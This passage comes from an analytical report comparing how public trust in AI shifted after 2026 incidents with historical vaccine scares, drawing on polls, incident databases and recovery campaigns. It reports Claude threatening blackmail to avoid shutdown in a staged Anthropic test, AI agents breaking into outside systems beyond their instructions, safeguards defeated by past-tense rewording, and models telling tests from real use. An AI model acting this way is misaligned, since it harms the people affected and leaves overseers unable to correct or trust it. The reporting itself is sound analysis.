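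Politics also accounts for part of the change. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares surveys from late 2024 and July 2026. The share of Democrats with confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%. Bad news about AI safety is unlikely to have made Republicans more confident, so party loyalty must explain at least the rise among them. Laughlin dates the decline among Democrats to the months after October 2025, well before the incidents.

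After July, AI developers gave people another reason to worry. Several AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September, and 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news. That month, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. People who became more anxious in September may have been reacting to these warnings without ever having heard of Hugging Face. Pandey also points to falling technology shares, scandals involving company leaders and local anger about data centres.

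A September Quinnipiac poll suggests that the break-ins did not dominate people's thinking. It asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm on their own. Although the summer's news had been about agents acting outside their instructions, only 33% chose the agents, while 52% chose the people. There is no earlier reading to show whether 33% was an increase.

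### How low trust limits the fall

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, so trust measured this way can't fall by more than 24 points. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell by 61 points after the Dengvaxia scare, but it had started at 82%.

A low starting point also makes a fall harder to detect. Suppose an incident causes one in five of the people who trust an institution to stop trusting it. If 90% trusted it beforehand, trust would fall to 72%, a drop that almost any poll would detect. If 24% trusted it, trust would fall by about five points to 19%, which is close to the smallest change that two polls of 1,400 people can distinguish from chance.

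The people who lost trust early may also have been the most easily put off. Those who still trusted AI companies in 2026 had kept that trust through years of stories about misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. Someone who already thinks a company is careless learns little from one more example.

The question's wording is a more likely reason than low trust that Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure hardly moved. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and a break-in at a software company doesn't affect most people's daily lives. Americans could have lost trust in OpenAI over the summer and still given the same answer. Low trust doesn't explain the result, because 45% of Americans in March did not expect AI to do more harm than good, which left the figure plenty of room to rise.

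Distrust can also become more intense without becoming more common. Quinnipiac's 74% includes both people with "not so much" trust and those with "none at all", so it doesn't change when someone moves from the first group to the second. Something like this may have happened between the Rutgers surveys, when overall confidence in AI stayed flat but the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%. Most of that rise must have come before the incidents, since the later survey ended on 1 August, but it shows that a pollster who tracked only trust could miss a change in feeling.

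### Differences between companies

If people hold particular developers responsible, polls about each company should show it. Morning Consult asks Americans every day whether they trust thousands of brands to do the right thing. Laughlin's figures from March and April 2026 show net trust just before the incidents, which is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust over a year |
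|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 points |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |

These results are better than one would expect from the 74%. People seem to think more kindly of a product they recognise than of the executives behind it, and Morning Consult, unlike many pollsters, makes it easy for respondents to say they have no opinion. Nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic. For them, news that Claude had broken into a real system would have been one of the first things they learned about the company, whereas a similar story about Google would have reached many people who already used and liked its products.

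A later survey does not prove that trust collapsed. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab found that over three-quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). About 70% said the same of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. In the spring, only 9% of Americans had distrusted Anthropic. But the August survey covered only young adults, and Laughlin found that Gen Z trusted AI brands least of any generation. It also asked about a person rather than a company, and someone who has never heard of Amodei can truthfully say they don't trust him. The similar scores for the three executives suggest that many respondents were judging AI bosses as a group.

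Morning Consult's own daily figures for July to October would be a much better test. They are based on the same question throughout, and they cover both companies whose models had broken into outside systems and companies that had reported no such break-ins.

### Differences between countries

Distrust of AI is much stronger in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. In April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain, 7 in Australia and 3 in Canada. Over the previous year, it rose ten points in India and nearly five in Britain, and fell slightly in the United States. Japan and several European countries were close to the American level, so language doesn't fully explain the differences.

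Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar divide, using surveys that mostly date from 2025. Across 30 countries, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year, although slightly more people said the products made them nervous. Some of the gap between countries may come from differences in who answers the surveys. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people, who are often keener on technology.

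Hardly any polling from outside the United States covers the period after July. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people in Britain told YouGov they were not fans of the big AI companies. This can't be compared with the spring figure for ChatGPT, which measured trust in a product rather than liking for a company.

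India and Nigeria would be the most informative places to look, because most people there trusted ChatGPT. If American opinion held steady only because trust was already low, the same news should have caused a larger fall in those two countries. If trust did not fall there either, the incidents probably mattered little to the public anywhere.

### The lawsuits over suicides

Families had begun suing chatbot companies over suicides well before 2026. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death. These cases resemble the vaccine scares more closely than a break-in does, because each involves a named victim and grieving parents who blame a product.

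Morning Consult found that average net trust in ten AI brands rose from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The rise spanned OpenAI's withdrawal of the faulty GPT-4o update in spring 2025 and continued for about two months after the Raine lawsuit. Neither event reversed the trend, though either could have caused a brief dip that the published figures don't show.

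Laughlin observes that the turn after October coincided with layoffs that companies attributed to AI, with deepfakes, and with mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. Because these happened at the same time, the timing doesn't show which of them mattered. The figures for individual brands offer slightly more evidence. OpenAI and Character.AI, both of which families had sued over suicides, lost 2.2 and 2.5 points of net trust over the year, while Perplexity, an AI search company, lost 5.4 and Elon Musk's xAI lost 5.5. If the lawsuits had driven the decline, and people had blamed the companies concerned, OpenAI and Character.AI should have lost the most. Google's Gemini gained six points, so the damage did not spread evenly to every AI brand either.

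### People use AI they don't trust

Americans' use of AI has grown despite their distrust of it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21%. Rutgers found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool by July 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. These figures stop at about the time of the first disclosures, so they can't show whether anyone stopped using AI because of the incidents.

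People who use AI more trust it more. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which uses data from November 2025, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in the information AI gave them, compared with 20% of people who had never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trusted AI would also be the most likely to use it every day. If use alone built trust, national trust should have risen as AI spread after 2024, but it has not. In the Rutgers survey, daily users were also about as likely to be worried about AI as adults overall (48% compared with 50%).

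Convenience and pressure explain some of this. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed Americans said their job requires them to use AI. People also limit what they use it for. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to imagine proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human, only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human. A parent who distrusts a vaccine has to accept or refuse it, but someone who distrusts a chatbot can still use it for recipes and ignore its medical advice.

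Much of the distrust therefore appears as support for regulation. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. This demand also predates the incidents. In March, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

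Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's comparison, where the average was 54%. Morning Consult found in May that Americans trusted the federal government to use AI responsibly less than they trusted AI companies to (net trust of −28 against −14). Quinnipiac's question about independent standards didn't specify who would set them, which may be one reason so many people agreed.

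Distrust may also have influenced votes on data centres, but a vote against one is weak evidence that the voter distrusts the safety claims of the company that would use it. Pandey reports that in the November midterm elections people voted against data centres in 40 of 41 cases. But opponents of a local data centre had given more practical reasons in a March Quinnipiac poll, where 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise from a list of three.

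## Which features of the vaccine case do not carry over to AI?

American opinion of AI barely moved after the incidents of 2026. Low trust may not be the only reason, because AI differs from vaccines in several ways. Most of these make trust in AI more fragile. AI safety claims rest on weaker evidence, one fault can affect every copy of a model, the companies selling it warn of disaster, and nobody vouches for AI as doctors do for vaccines. But people notice AI's benefits every day, which keeps them using it even when they distrust the companies that make it.

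### Who gathers the evidence

Vaccine manufacturers usually run the approval trials for their own products, but other researchers can check the results afterwards. The large Danish study of MMR and autism, for example, used health records that no manufacturer controlled.

For a general AI model, which can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject, most of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between how models perform in tests and how they behave in real use. In one study it cites, language models adjusted to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a good test result may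 be weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

Vaccine researchers can estimate how often a reaction follows a dose. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

Outsiders can do little to check AI developers' safety claims. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't build their own to study. Stanford HAI compared seven leading models and found that only one developer had published results on more than two of nine shared tests of safety and responsibility, though nearly all publish scores on shared tests of ability. Companies run other safety tests internally, but outsiders can't compare the results. Developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI also notes that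 independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

Better evidence might not prevent an AI scare, since large studies did not stop some parents from refusing MMR. But the lack of better evidence will matter more after a scare. Health officials could point to studies by people who did not sell the vaccine, while an AI developer accused of causing harm has little to show except its own tests.

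### What incident databases count

People outside AI companies mostly track harm through databases of news reports, and the totals depend heavily on how each database collects its cases. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found 435 in January 2026 alone.

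*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that counts of AI incidents usually reflect reporting more than how often incidents occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, finds that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Developers can collect much better data, including logs of what a system did, but outsiders can't analyse reports that stay inside the company, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

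Spontaneous reports of illness after vaccination have similar faults, but health agencies know roughly how many doses people have received. AI incident databases have no comparable count of how often people use AI systems. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one for a single kind of harm. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

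| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the rate of harmful conversations nearly halved, but their number rose by two-thirds because many more people were using chatbots. Someone who saw only the rising number of cases would think chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

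The estimates are rough, and Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on use having grown while harm per use fell. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and assumed that other companies' users and chatbots were similar. They also took the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's tests of its models on "challenging" conversations, so the estimates probably overstate the harm.

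Counts of AI harms in 2025 differed widely between news databases. The OECD monitor yielded four harms, from three cases. The AI Incident Database yielded between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of its entries covered large groups of users or chatbots. With estimates ranging from four to four million, nobody has an agreed rate for putting a frightening story in context.

### Models that last months

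Doctors have given much the same MMR vaccine for decades, so a study published in 2019 still applies to a child vaccinated today. An AI model, by contrast, may be out of date before anyone has finished studying it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, updated it in October and launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update to the first International AI Safety Report because the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

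Safety can change just as quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025. The share fell to about 20% in August and 8% from October, so quoting the July figure in December would have overstated the problem about sevenfold.

Developers replace AI models quickly, so a good safety record is less reassuring. The next model may have new faults, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. The public may not notice the change, because people trust or distrust "ChatGPT" rather than a particular model, and their trust can carry over to a new model even when the evidence about the old one no longer applies. A bad record also becomes less relevant when a model is replaced, and a developer can often say truthfully that it has withdrawn the model that failed.

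The short life of an AI model would matter less if someone counted the harms it caused. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so a model in use for only three months can produce more data than many vaccines do in years. That is enough to detect immediate harm, but not harm that appears late, as Dengvaxia's did, or builds up slowly. If a chatbot gradually made people more isolated, its developer would probably replace it before researchers could measure the effect.

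### Faults that many copies share

Serious reactions to a licensed vaccine are usually rare and depend partly on the recipient's body, so one child's reaction is weak evidence of what will happen to the next. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a trick that defeats the safeguards on one will usually work on the others. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to defeat the safeguards.

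A few AI models now underlie products in health care, finance and education, so one fault can cause failures in all of them. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a staged test in which Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and threatened to reveal the affair of the only fictional employee who could prevent it. Anthropic says that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail. The researchers designed the test to leave the model few options, so it can't show how often this would happen in normal use. But it suggests that a fault in one company's model can be a reason to worry about the others.

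The worst possible outcome differs too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vaccine seriously harms one person every day, while an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of an accident that harms a million people and otherwise harms nobody. On average, the AI system harms 100 people a day, 100 times as many as the vaccine. Yet it has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 1,000 days without an accident, and if it does, its record will look better than the vaccine's.

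Nobody knows whether any real AI system carries such a risk. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

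A strong public reaction to one failure, or even to a near miss, can therefore be reasonable if it reveals a fault that many systems share. For this reason, trust in AI is, and should be, more fragile than trust in vaccines. But a company can often repair all the identical copies of a system at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas nobody can take back an injection.

### Sellers who warn of disaster

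Vaccine manufacturers don't tell customers that their products might cause a global catastrophe, but some AI developers do. In a December 2025 letter, *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that exaggerated talk of danger had done "real damage" to trust. He blamed leading AI companies for much of it, saying they compare AI to nuclear weapons to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful. As evidence of distrust, he cited a poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, compared with 10% and 54% in China.

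In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) describes how airlines in the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their advertising, because these might make people think of a crash. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had thought it was satire.

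The parallel with airlines is imperfect because they could leave safety out of their advertisements while inspectors and compulsory briefings dealt with it elsewhere. Neither Ng nor Gioino measured how much the warnings had changed anyone's opinion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blames the distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases, though he has an obvious interest in that explanation.

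Polls can't settle the matter. Fear of job losses is the best-documented reason for the decline in opinion of AI, which seems to count against Ng's focus on talk of catastrophe. But Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, so company leaders may have added to that fear. Researchers could test this by showing randomly assigned groups a company's warning, a promise of benefits or neither, then measuring their trust in the company and in AI generally.

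A company that believed its product was dangerous and kept quiet would deserve less trust, which is the best reply to Ng. Sanofi's announcement about Dengvaxia badly damaged Filipinos' confidence in vaccines, but families needed to know that some of their children were at greater risk. In the letter, Ng asks people in AI to speak truthfully about both benefits and harms, so Ng would not object to an honest warning. The disagreement is over whether the warnings are true. If they are marketing, Ng is right that companies should stop. If they are sincere and well founded, stopping would make the public more trusting even though the companies would deserve less trust.

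A company that is honest about the risks of its products must still act on what it says. Bengio complained to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and that they say they are locked in a race to make AI more powerful. Critics have also accused Anthropic of "safety theater". CBS News reports that Amodei answered that people can verify some of the company's claims now, while others depend on the future.

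The warnings make trust fragile whether or not people believe them. They give believers a reason to fear the product and skeptics a reason to doubt the company's other statements, including its safety claims. The warnings have not driven away business customers, and about 300,000 were using Claude by November 2025, but those customers may be judging the product's usefulness more than its safety.

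### Benefits people can see

Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter sees the benefit within seconds, whereas a parent whose vaccinated child never catches measles can't tell whether the vaccine made the difference. In a 2025 survey of 30 countries, 56% of people expected AI to save them time, according to Stanford HAI. Because its benefits are easier to see, AI use is less likely than vaccination to fall when trust does, which helps explain why Americans used AI more while trusting it no more than before.

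Regular use may also protect trust against a single bad story. In Betsch's experiments, people seemed to estimate a vaccine's risk from the accounts they had read. A daily user of a chatbot can weigh hundreds of uneventful conversations against one alarming report, while most parents have only a few vaccinations to go by. The user's experience is a poor guide to rare disasters, though, because getting good recipes from a model doesn't show whether it could break into a company's computers.

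Some of AI's benefits are invisible. A crash that a driverless car avoids is as hard to notice as a case of measles that a vaccine prevents. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin notes that driverless cars stalled by a power cut in San Francisco made the local news, while the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes with human drivers on an average day did not. He argues that being safe and feeling safe are different problems, and that medicine has spent 30 years learning to manage the gap between them.

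### Who can refuse

A parent who refuses MMR exposes other children to measles, so health officials can ask parents to vaccinate for other people's sake. AI developers can't make the same appeal, because someone who refuses to use a chatbot usually endangers nobody. More often, people harm others by using AI. Bengio and colleagues give the example of making intimate images of people without their consent. Since the victims suffer the harm, developers have less financial reason to prevent it.

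Refusing to use AI also gives little protection. A person who has never opened a chatbot may still apply for a job at a company that uses AI to choose whom to interview, or cross the road in front of a driverless car. Amodei replied "No one. Honestly, no one" when an interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make decisions about the technology (Fortune, 2025).

People who can't refuse a technology themselves can still try to stop it through politics. In the Manila Times column, Ngaire Woods recalled that public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster led Germany to shut all its nuclear power plants. Woods also cited genetically modified food, which European countries considered banning in the late 1990s. By 2020 only 27% of Americans thought such food was safe, although about 88% of scientists in one survey did. *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do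 About It* reports that local protests have already ended a Google plan to build a data centre in Indiana.

Everyday use of AI is therefore less fragile than vaccination, but permission to build and sell it may be more fragile. Parents usually refuse vaccines one family at a time, while a government can stop a technology for everyone, including people who trust it. Governments can do this to vaccines too, as the Philippines did with Dengvaxia. With AI, though, anyone who looks only at the number of users may miss the distrust until it appears in a vote or a new law.

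### Who vouches for AI

Few parents read vaccine studies, but many can ask a doctor or nurse they know. Trust in more distant authorities is less secure. In an American survey described in TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, the share of respondents who trusted the CDC's advice fell from 75% to about 50% between 2022 and 2025, while trust in local public health officials fell from 82% to 70%.

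Many of the doctors who might vouch for medical AI have doubts about it. In an Edelman poll reported by Health Populi (2025), 33% of health care workers rejected AI at work and 31% embraced it. The ASCO Post describes a survey of 10,035 people, mostly men, in which most respondents trusted medical AI less than they trusted physicians.

Employers are another possibility, since Edelman finds that people trust them more than government, the media or charities. But an employer who recommends AI may hope to save money by cutting staff. Ng observes that the public often takes "higher productivity" to mean layoffs or more money for the boss.

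AI scientists know the most about the technology, and they are far more optimistic than the public. Stanford HAI reported that 84% of AI experts but 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over 20 years. However, these experts work in the field they are judging, and leading scientists disagree in public about the danger. Ng describes much of the alarm as hype, while Bengio told the Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat.

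In Britain, vaccination fell much further during the whooping cough scare, when doctors were divided, than during the MMR scare, when most of them supported the vaccine. This is only weak evidence that such disagreement matters, because the two scares also differed in other ways. But a worried parent in 1998 could usually find a trusted doctor who recommended MMR. Worried AI users have nobody comparable to ask, which makes trust in AI more fragile and probably harder to repair.

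### Is public doubt about AI a mistake?

In the best-known vaccine scares, parents feared a harm that the vaccine did not cause, but many doubts about AI are well founded. The most serious objection to comparing AI with vaccines is that it makes doubt about AI look like an error that companies should correct with better persuasion. Woods, who made the comparison, called the public's worries about jobs, surveillance and concentrated power "not unfounded", and noted that bereaved parents are suing technology companies over their children's deaths. Bengio and the other scientists who reviewed the evidence also doubt that a developer can guarantee its model's behaviour.

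The vaccine record is useful for predicting how trust changes, even when the distrust is justified. It includes people who were right to be suspicious. Cutter's vaccine paralysed children, Changsheng falsified its records, and French colonial doctors forced harmful drugs on villagers. Some patterns appear both in these cases and in the false alarms, including distrust that spreads to other products or lasts for decades.

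The comparison can't show whether a particular doubt about AI is justified, because that depends on the evidence for the specific claim. Someone who thinks Waymo's cars injure more people per mile than human drivers do is probably wrong, and better information might help. But someone who distrusts a company because its models have broken into other organisations' systems has a good reason, and the company should fix the fault before trying to change that person's mind.

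The public can also worry too little. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans using 24 scenarios, based on real incidents, about an imaginary chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures that users can see, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, when a developer collects data or decides how to release a model. If they learned more about how companies build AI, some might reasonably trust it less.

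## What brought vaccination back, and did trust return with it?

Vaccination recovered after most of the scares, though often not fully. England regained all the MMR coverage it had lost, and Denmark regained most of its lost HPV coverage. Ireland, Colombia and Japan have so far regained between half and two-thirds of the HPV coverage they lost. Trust also recovered in England and Denmark, where researchers surveyed parents, but it did not always rise and fall with vaccination. By 2019, English parents were more willing to vaccinate than at any time in 14 years, yet coverage had been falling for about five years.

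Governments usually tried several things at once, so it is hard to say which worked. The evidence from randomised trials is clearer. Reminders and pre-booked appointments have raised vaccination more reliably than persuasion. Telling people openly about a vaccine's drawbacks has raised trust but made people less willing to have the vaccine.

### How far HPV vaccination recovered

| Country | Before the scare | Lowest | 2024 | Main response |
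|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% | National campaign, 2017–2019 |
| Ireland | Above 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% | Alliance of health groups and campaign, 2017–2019 |
| Colombia | Above 90% | 6% (2016) | 60% | Training for health workers from 2015, regional campaign from 2018 |
| Japan | 70–80% | 0% (2015) | 39% | Official recommendation restored, 2022 |

These figures, from Ellingson and colleagues, are for girls who had received at least one dose. By 2024 Denmark had regained about seven-eighths of the coverage it had lost, Ireland and Colombia about three-fifths, and Japan about half.

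Danish doctors and officials first restated the evidence that the HPV vaccine was safe. According to *Vaccination against HPV* (Bigaard and Franceschi, 2020), this failed, and many people thought the experts arrogant. In 2017 the Danish Health Authority, the Danish Medical Association and the Danish Cancer Society, where Bigaard works, started a joint campaign with money from parliament.

The organisers learned from focus groups that mothers usually made the decision and looked for information on Facebook. They set up a page where mothers could ask questions, and hired students to monitor it daily so that false claims did not take over, as they had on an earlier page. Along with facts, they published stories from women who had had cervical cancer and from parents who had hesitated before choosing to vaccinate. They used Instagram to reach girls aged 15 to 17, who could still get the vaccine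 for free.

Uptake doubled in 2017 and rose by another 20% in 2018. In 2019 doctors vaccinated 36,560 girls. A Danish year group has only about 33,000, so at least 3,500 of them must have been catching up on a missed vaccination.

The share of Danish parents in doubt about the HPV vaccine fell from 38% before the campaign to 14% in 2019, and the share who rejected it fell from 16% to 5%. No other recovery in HPV vaccination has comparable figures on belief, but Bigaard supplied these personally, without saying how they were collected. Half the parents still in doubt, or about 7% of all parents, still worried about serious side effects.

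In Ireland a charity, the Irish Cancer Society, took the lead, bringing together about three dozen health and welfare organisations in July 2017. Ministers and senior politicians backed the public campaign that followed. Laura Brennan, who had cervical cancer, spoke up for the vaccine until her death in 2019.

Irish officials also changed how schools offered the vaccine. Parents had said they needed time to look into it, so schools began sending home a leaflet in April about an injection due in the autumn. Officials wrote fact sheets for science teachers as well as health professionals, because parents trusted both groups.

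Colombia had no crisis communication plan. From 2015, medical societies issued statements that the vaccine was safe, and more than 5,000 health workers took an online course on vaccine safety. Coverage still reached its lowest point in 2016, so these measures did not work quickly, if they worked at all. In 2018 a cancer charity began a project in Arauca, one of the worst-affected regions, and Ellingson and colleagues report that vaccination there improved.

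Japan nearly restored its recommendation in December 2013, six months after suspending it, when the review committee classified the girls' symptoms as unrelated to the vaccine. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", the victims' group objected, and the government left the suspension in place. This happened repeatedly for years. The health ministry resumed the recommendation in April 2022, nearly nine years after the suspension, and offered free catch-up doses for three years to those born between 1997 and 2007.

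### How MMR recovered in England

By 2012–13, MMR coverage in England was back above its level before the scare, according to *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years*. It peaked at 92.7% the next year (Edelstein, Müller and colleagues, 2020, *Keep calm and carry on vaccinating*). The recovery took about 15 years from Wakefield's paper, slightly less than Larson and colleagues estimated.

Anderson (2017), in *Communicating science-based messages on vaccines*, describes the government's campaign. Officials surveyed parents regularly and found that conflicting news reports had confused them. Parents asked for the facts, so officials produced leaflets and posters called "MMR: the facts". They also directly addressed many parents' worry that babies were too young to cope with three vaccines at once. Joanne Yarwood, who ran the information team, said it took more than ten years to rebuild parents'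 confidence.

Health services also ran catch-up campaigns in London in 2004 and nationwide in 2008 and 2013 for children who had missed the vaccine. The government's *Ready reckoner background document* says coverage among two-year-olds had been recovering since 2005, so the 2008 campaign cannot have started the recovery. Nobody knows how many older children that campaign reached, because the health service did not routinely measure coverage in children over five.

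Deer's revelations about Wakefield in February 2004 are another possible cause, but the timing makes this uncertain. Coverage rose slightly among children who turned two in 2004–05, and most of them had been due the injection before Deer's report appeared. Either some parents had their children vaccinated late, or confidence had already begun to return.

### Scares that officials contained

In September 2009 a 14-year-old girl in Coventry died hours after receiving the HPV vaccine at school. Within days, doctors found that a large, undiagnosed chest tumour had killed her. The scare did not disrupt HPV vaccination in Britain, and about 84% of girls in the target year group in England were still having the vaccine in 2018.

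Doctors could explain this death quickly because a post-mortem can reveal a tumour. But no single test could have shown Danish viewers what had caused a girl's years of headaches and tiredness. Even well-prepared officials may therefore be able to give a fast explanation for only some kinds of vaccine scare.

Brazil is a closer comparison, because two groups of girls developed similar symptoms in the same year. In 2014, 11 girls in Bertioga, in São Paulo state, reported headaches, fainting and paralysed legs after HPV vaccination. Neurologists and psychiatrists investigated promptly, found no link with the vaccine and concluded that the symptoms were psychological. All the girls recovered. National news outlets, which had sensationalised the story, began to emphasise that the vaccine was safe. By 2023, HPV vaccination coverage in the state was above the national average.

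In the Amazonian state of Acre, dozens of girls reported headaches, seizures and fainting, often after watching videos of similar cases. Nobody filed an official report until 2018, and the health ministry did not commission an inquiry until 2019. Psychiatrists reached the same conclusion as in São Paulo, but by then some doctors were claiming that the vaccine contained heavy metals. Mothers rejected the diagnosis, and most of the girls refused treatment. Coverage fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023, and some health workers still preferred not to recommend the vaccine that year.

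The prompt inquiry probably helped São Paulo, but Acre differed in other ways too. It had more sick girls, and its doctors were divided. Small outbreaks are also easier to investigate quickly, so São Paulo's smaller outbreak could explain both the quick inquiry and the mild effect on vaccination.

Panama is a weaker example. *Prevention and control of HPV infection and HPV-related cancers in Colombia* reports that Panamanian officials worked with journalists to respond quickly when news of Colombia's crisis arrived. Coverage was only 69% in 2017, though the paper attributes this to a vaccine shortage. Panama had no group of sick girls of its own, so its officials had an easier task.

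The British government moved quickly to reassure parents about the MMR vaccine in 1998, but uptake fell anyway. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests* (Hilton, Petticrew and Hunt, 2007) reports on focus groups held with 72 Scottish parents in 2002 and 2003 to learn whom they believed. Most thought politicians untrustworthy on health, and some also suspected their own doctors, who received payments linked to vaccination. Speaking sooner is unlikely to make a statement more convincing to parents who think the speaker has something to gain.

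Quickly clearing the HPV vaccine did not help in Japan either, because the committee that cleared it seemed to contradict itself a month later by suspending its recommendation.

### Why the recoveries don't prove that the campaigns worked

We can't be sure what a campaign achieved, because vaccination might have recovered anyway as journalists lost interest and parents stopped hearing alarming stories. Danish uptake had already recovered once without a national campaign, after the dip that began in 2013.

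The Danish campaign's effect is also hard to isolate because the campaign began just after the damaging television coverage ended. Ellingson and colleagues date that coverage from March 2015 to April 2017, and the campaign started in May 2017. Denmark had previously reminded parents about the HPV vaccine only when a girl turned 14, but from late 2019 it sent them an electronic notice when she turned 12. It also began vaccinating boys in 2019, which may have made the vaccine seem more routine. Ellingson and colleagues therefore say only that the campaign "coincided with" the recovery.

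Many Danish families had also only postponed the vaccine. The organisers would count a girl among the campaign's successes even if her mother had always meant to vaccinate her and the campaign had made no difference.

Denmark, Ireland and Colombia all ran campaigns and recovered to some extent, so comparing them can't show what a campaign adds. Acre comes closest to a case without a campaign. The health ministry took no special action there apart from the inquiry, and coverage has stayed low. This is consistent with campaigns being useful, but Acre is only one state, and doctors there were still spreading the alarm.

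A health service could test its campaign by starting it in randomly chosen regions and adding the others later, but few officials would want to delay help to some regions during a crisis. Existing trials instead test particular messages and methods, and most took place in calmer times.

### Can correcting a myth backfire?

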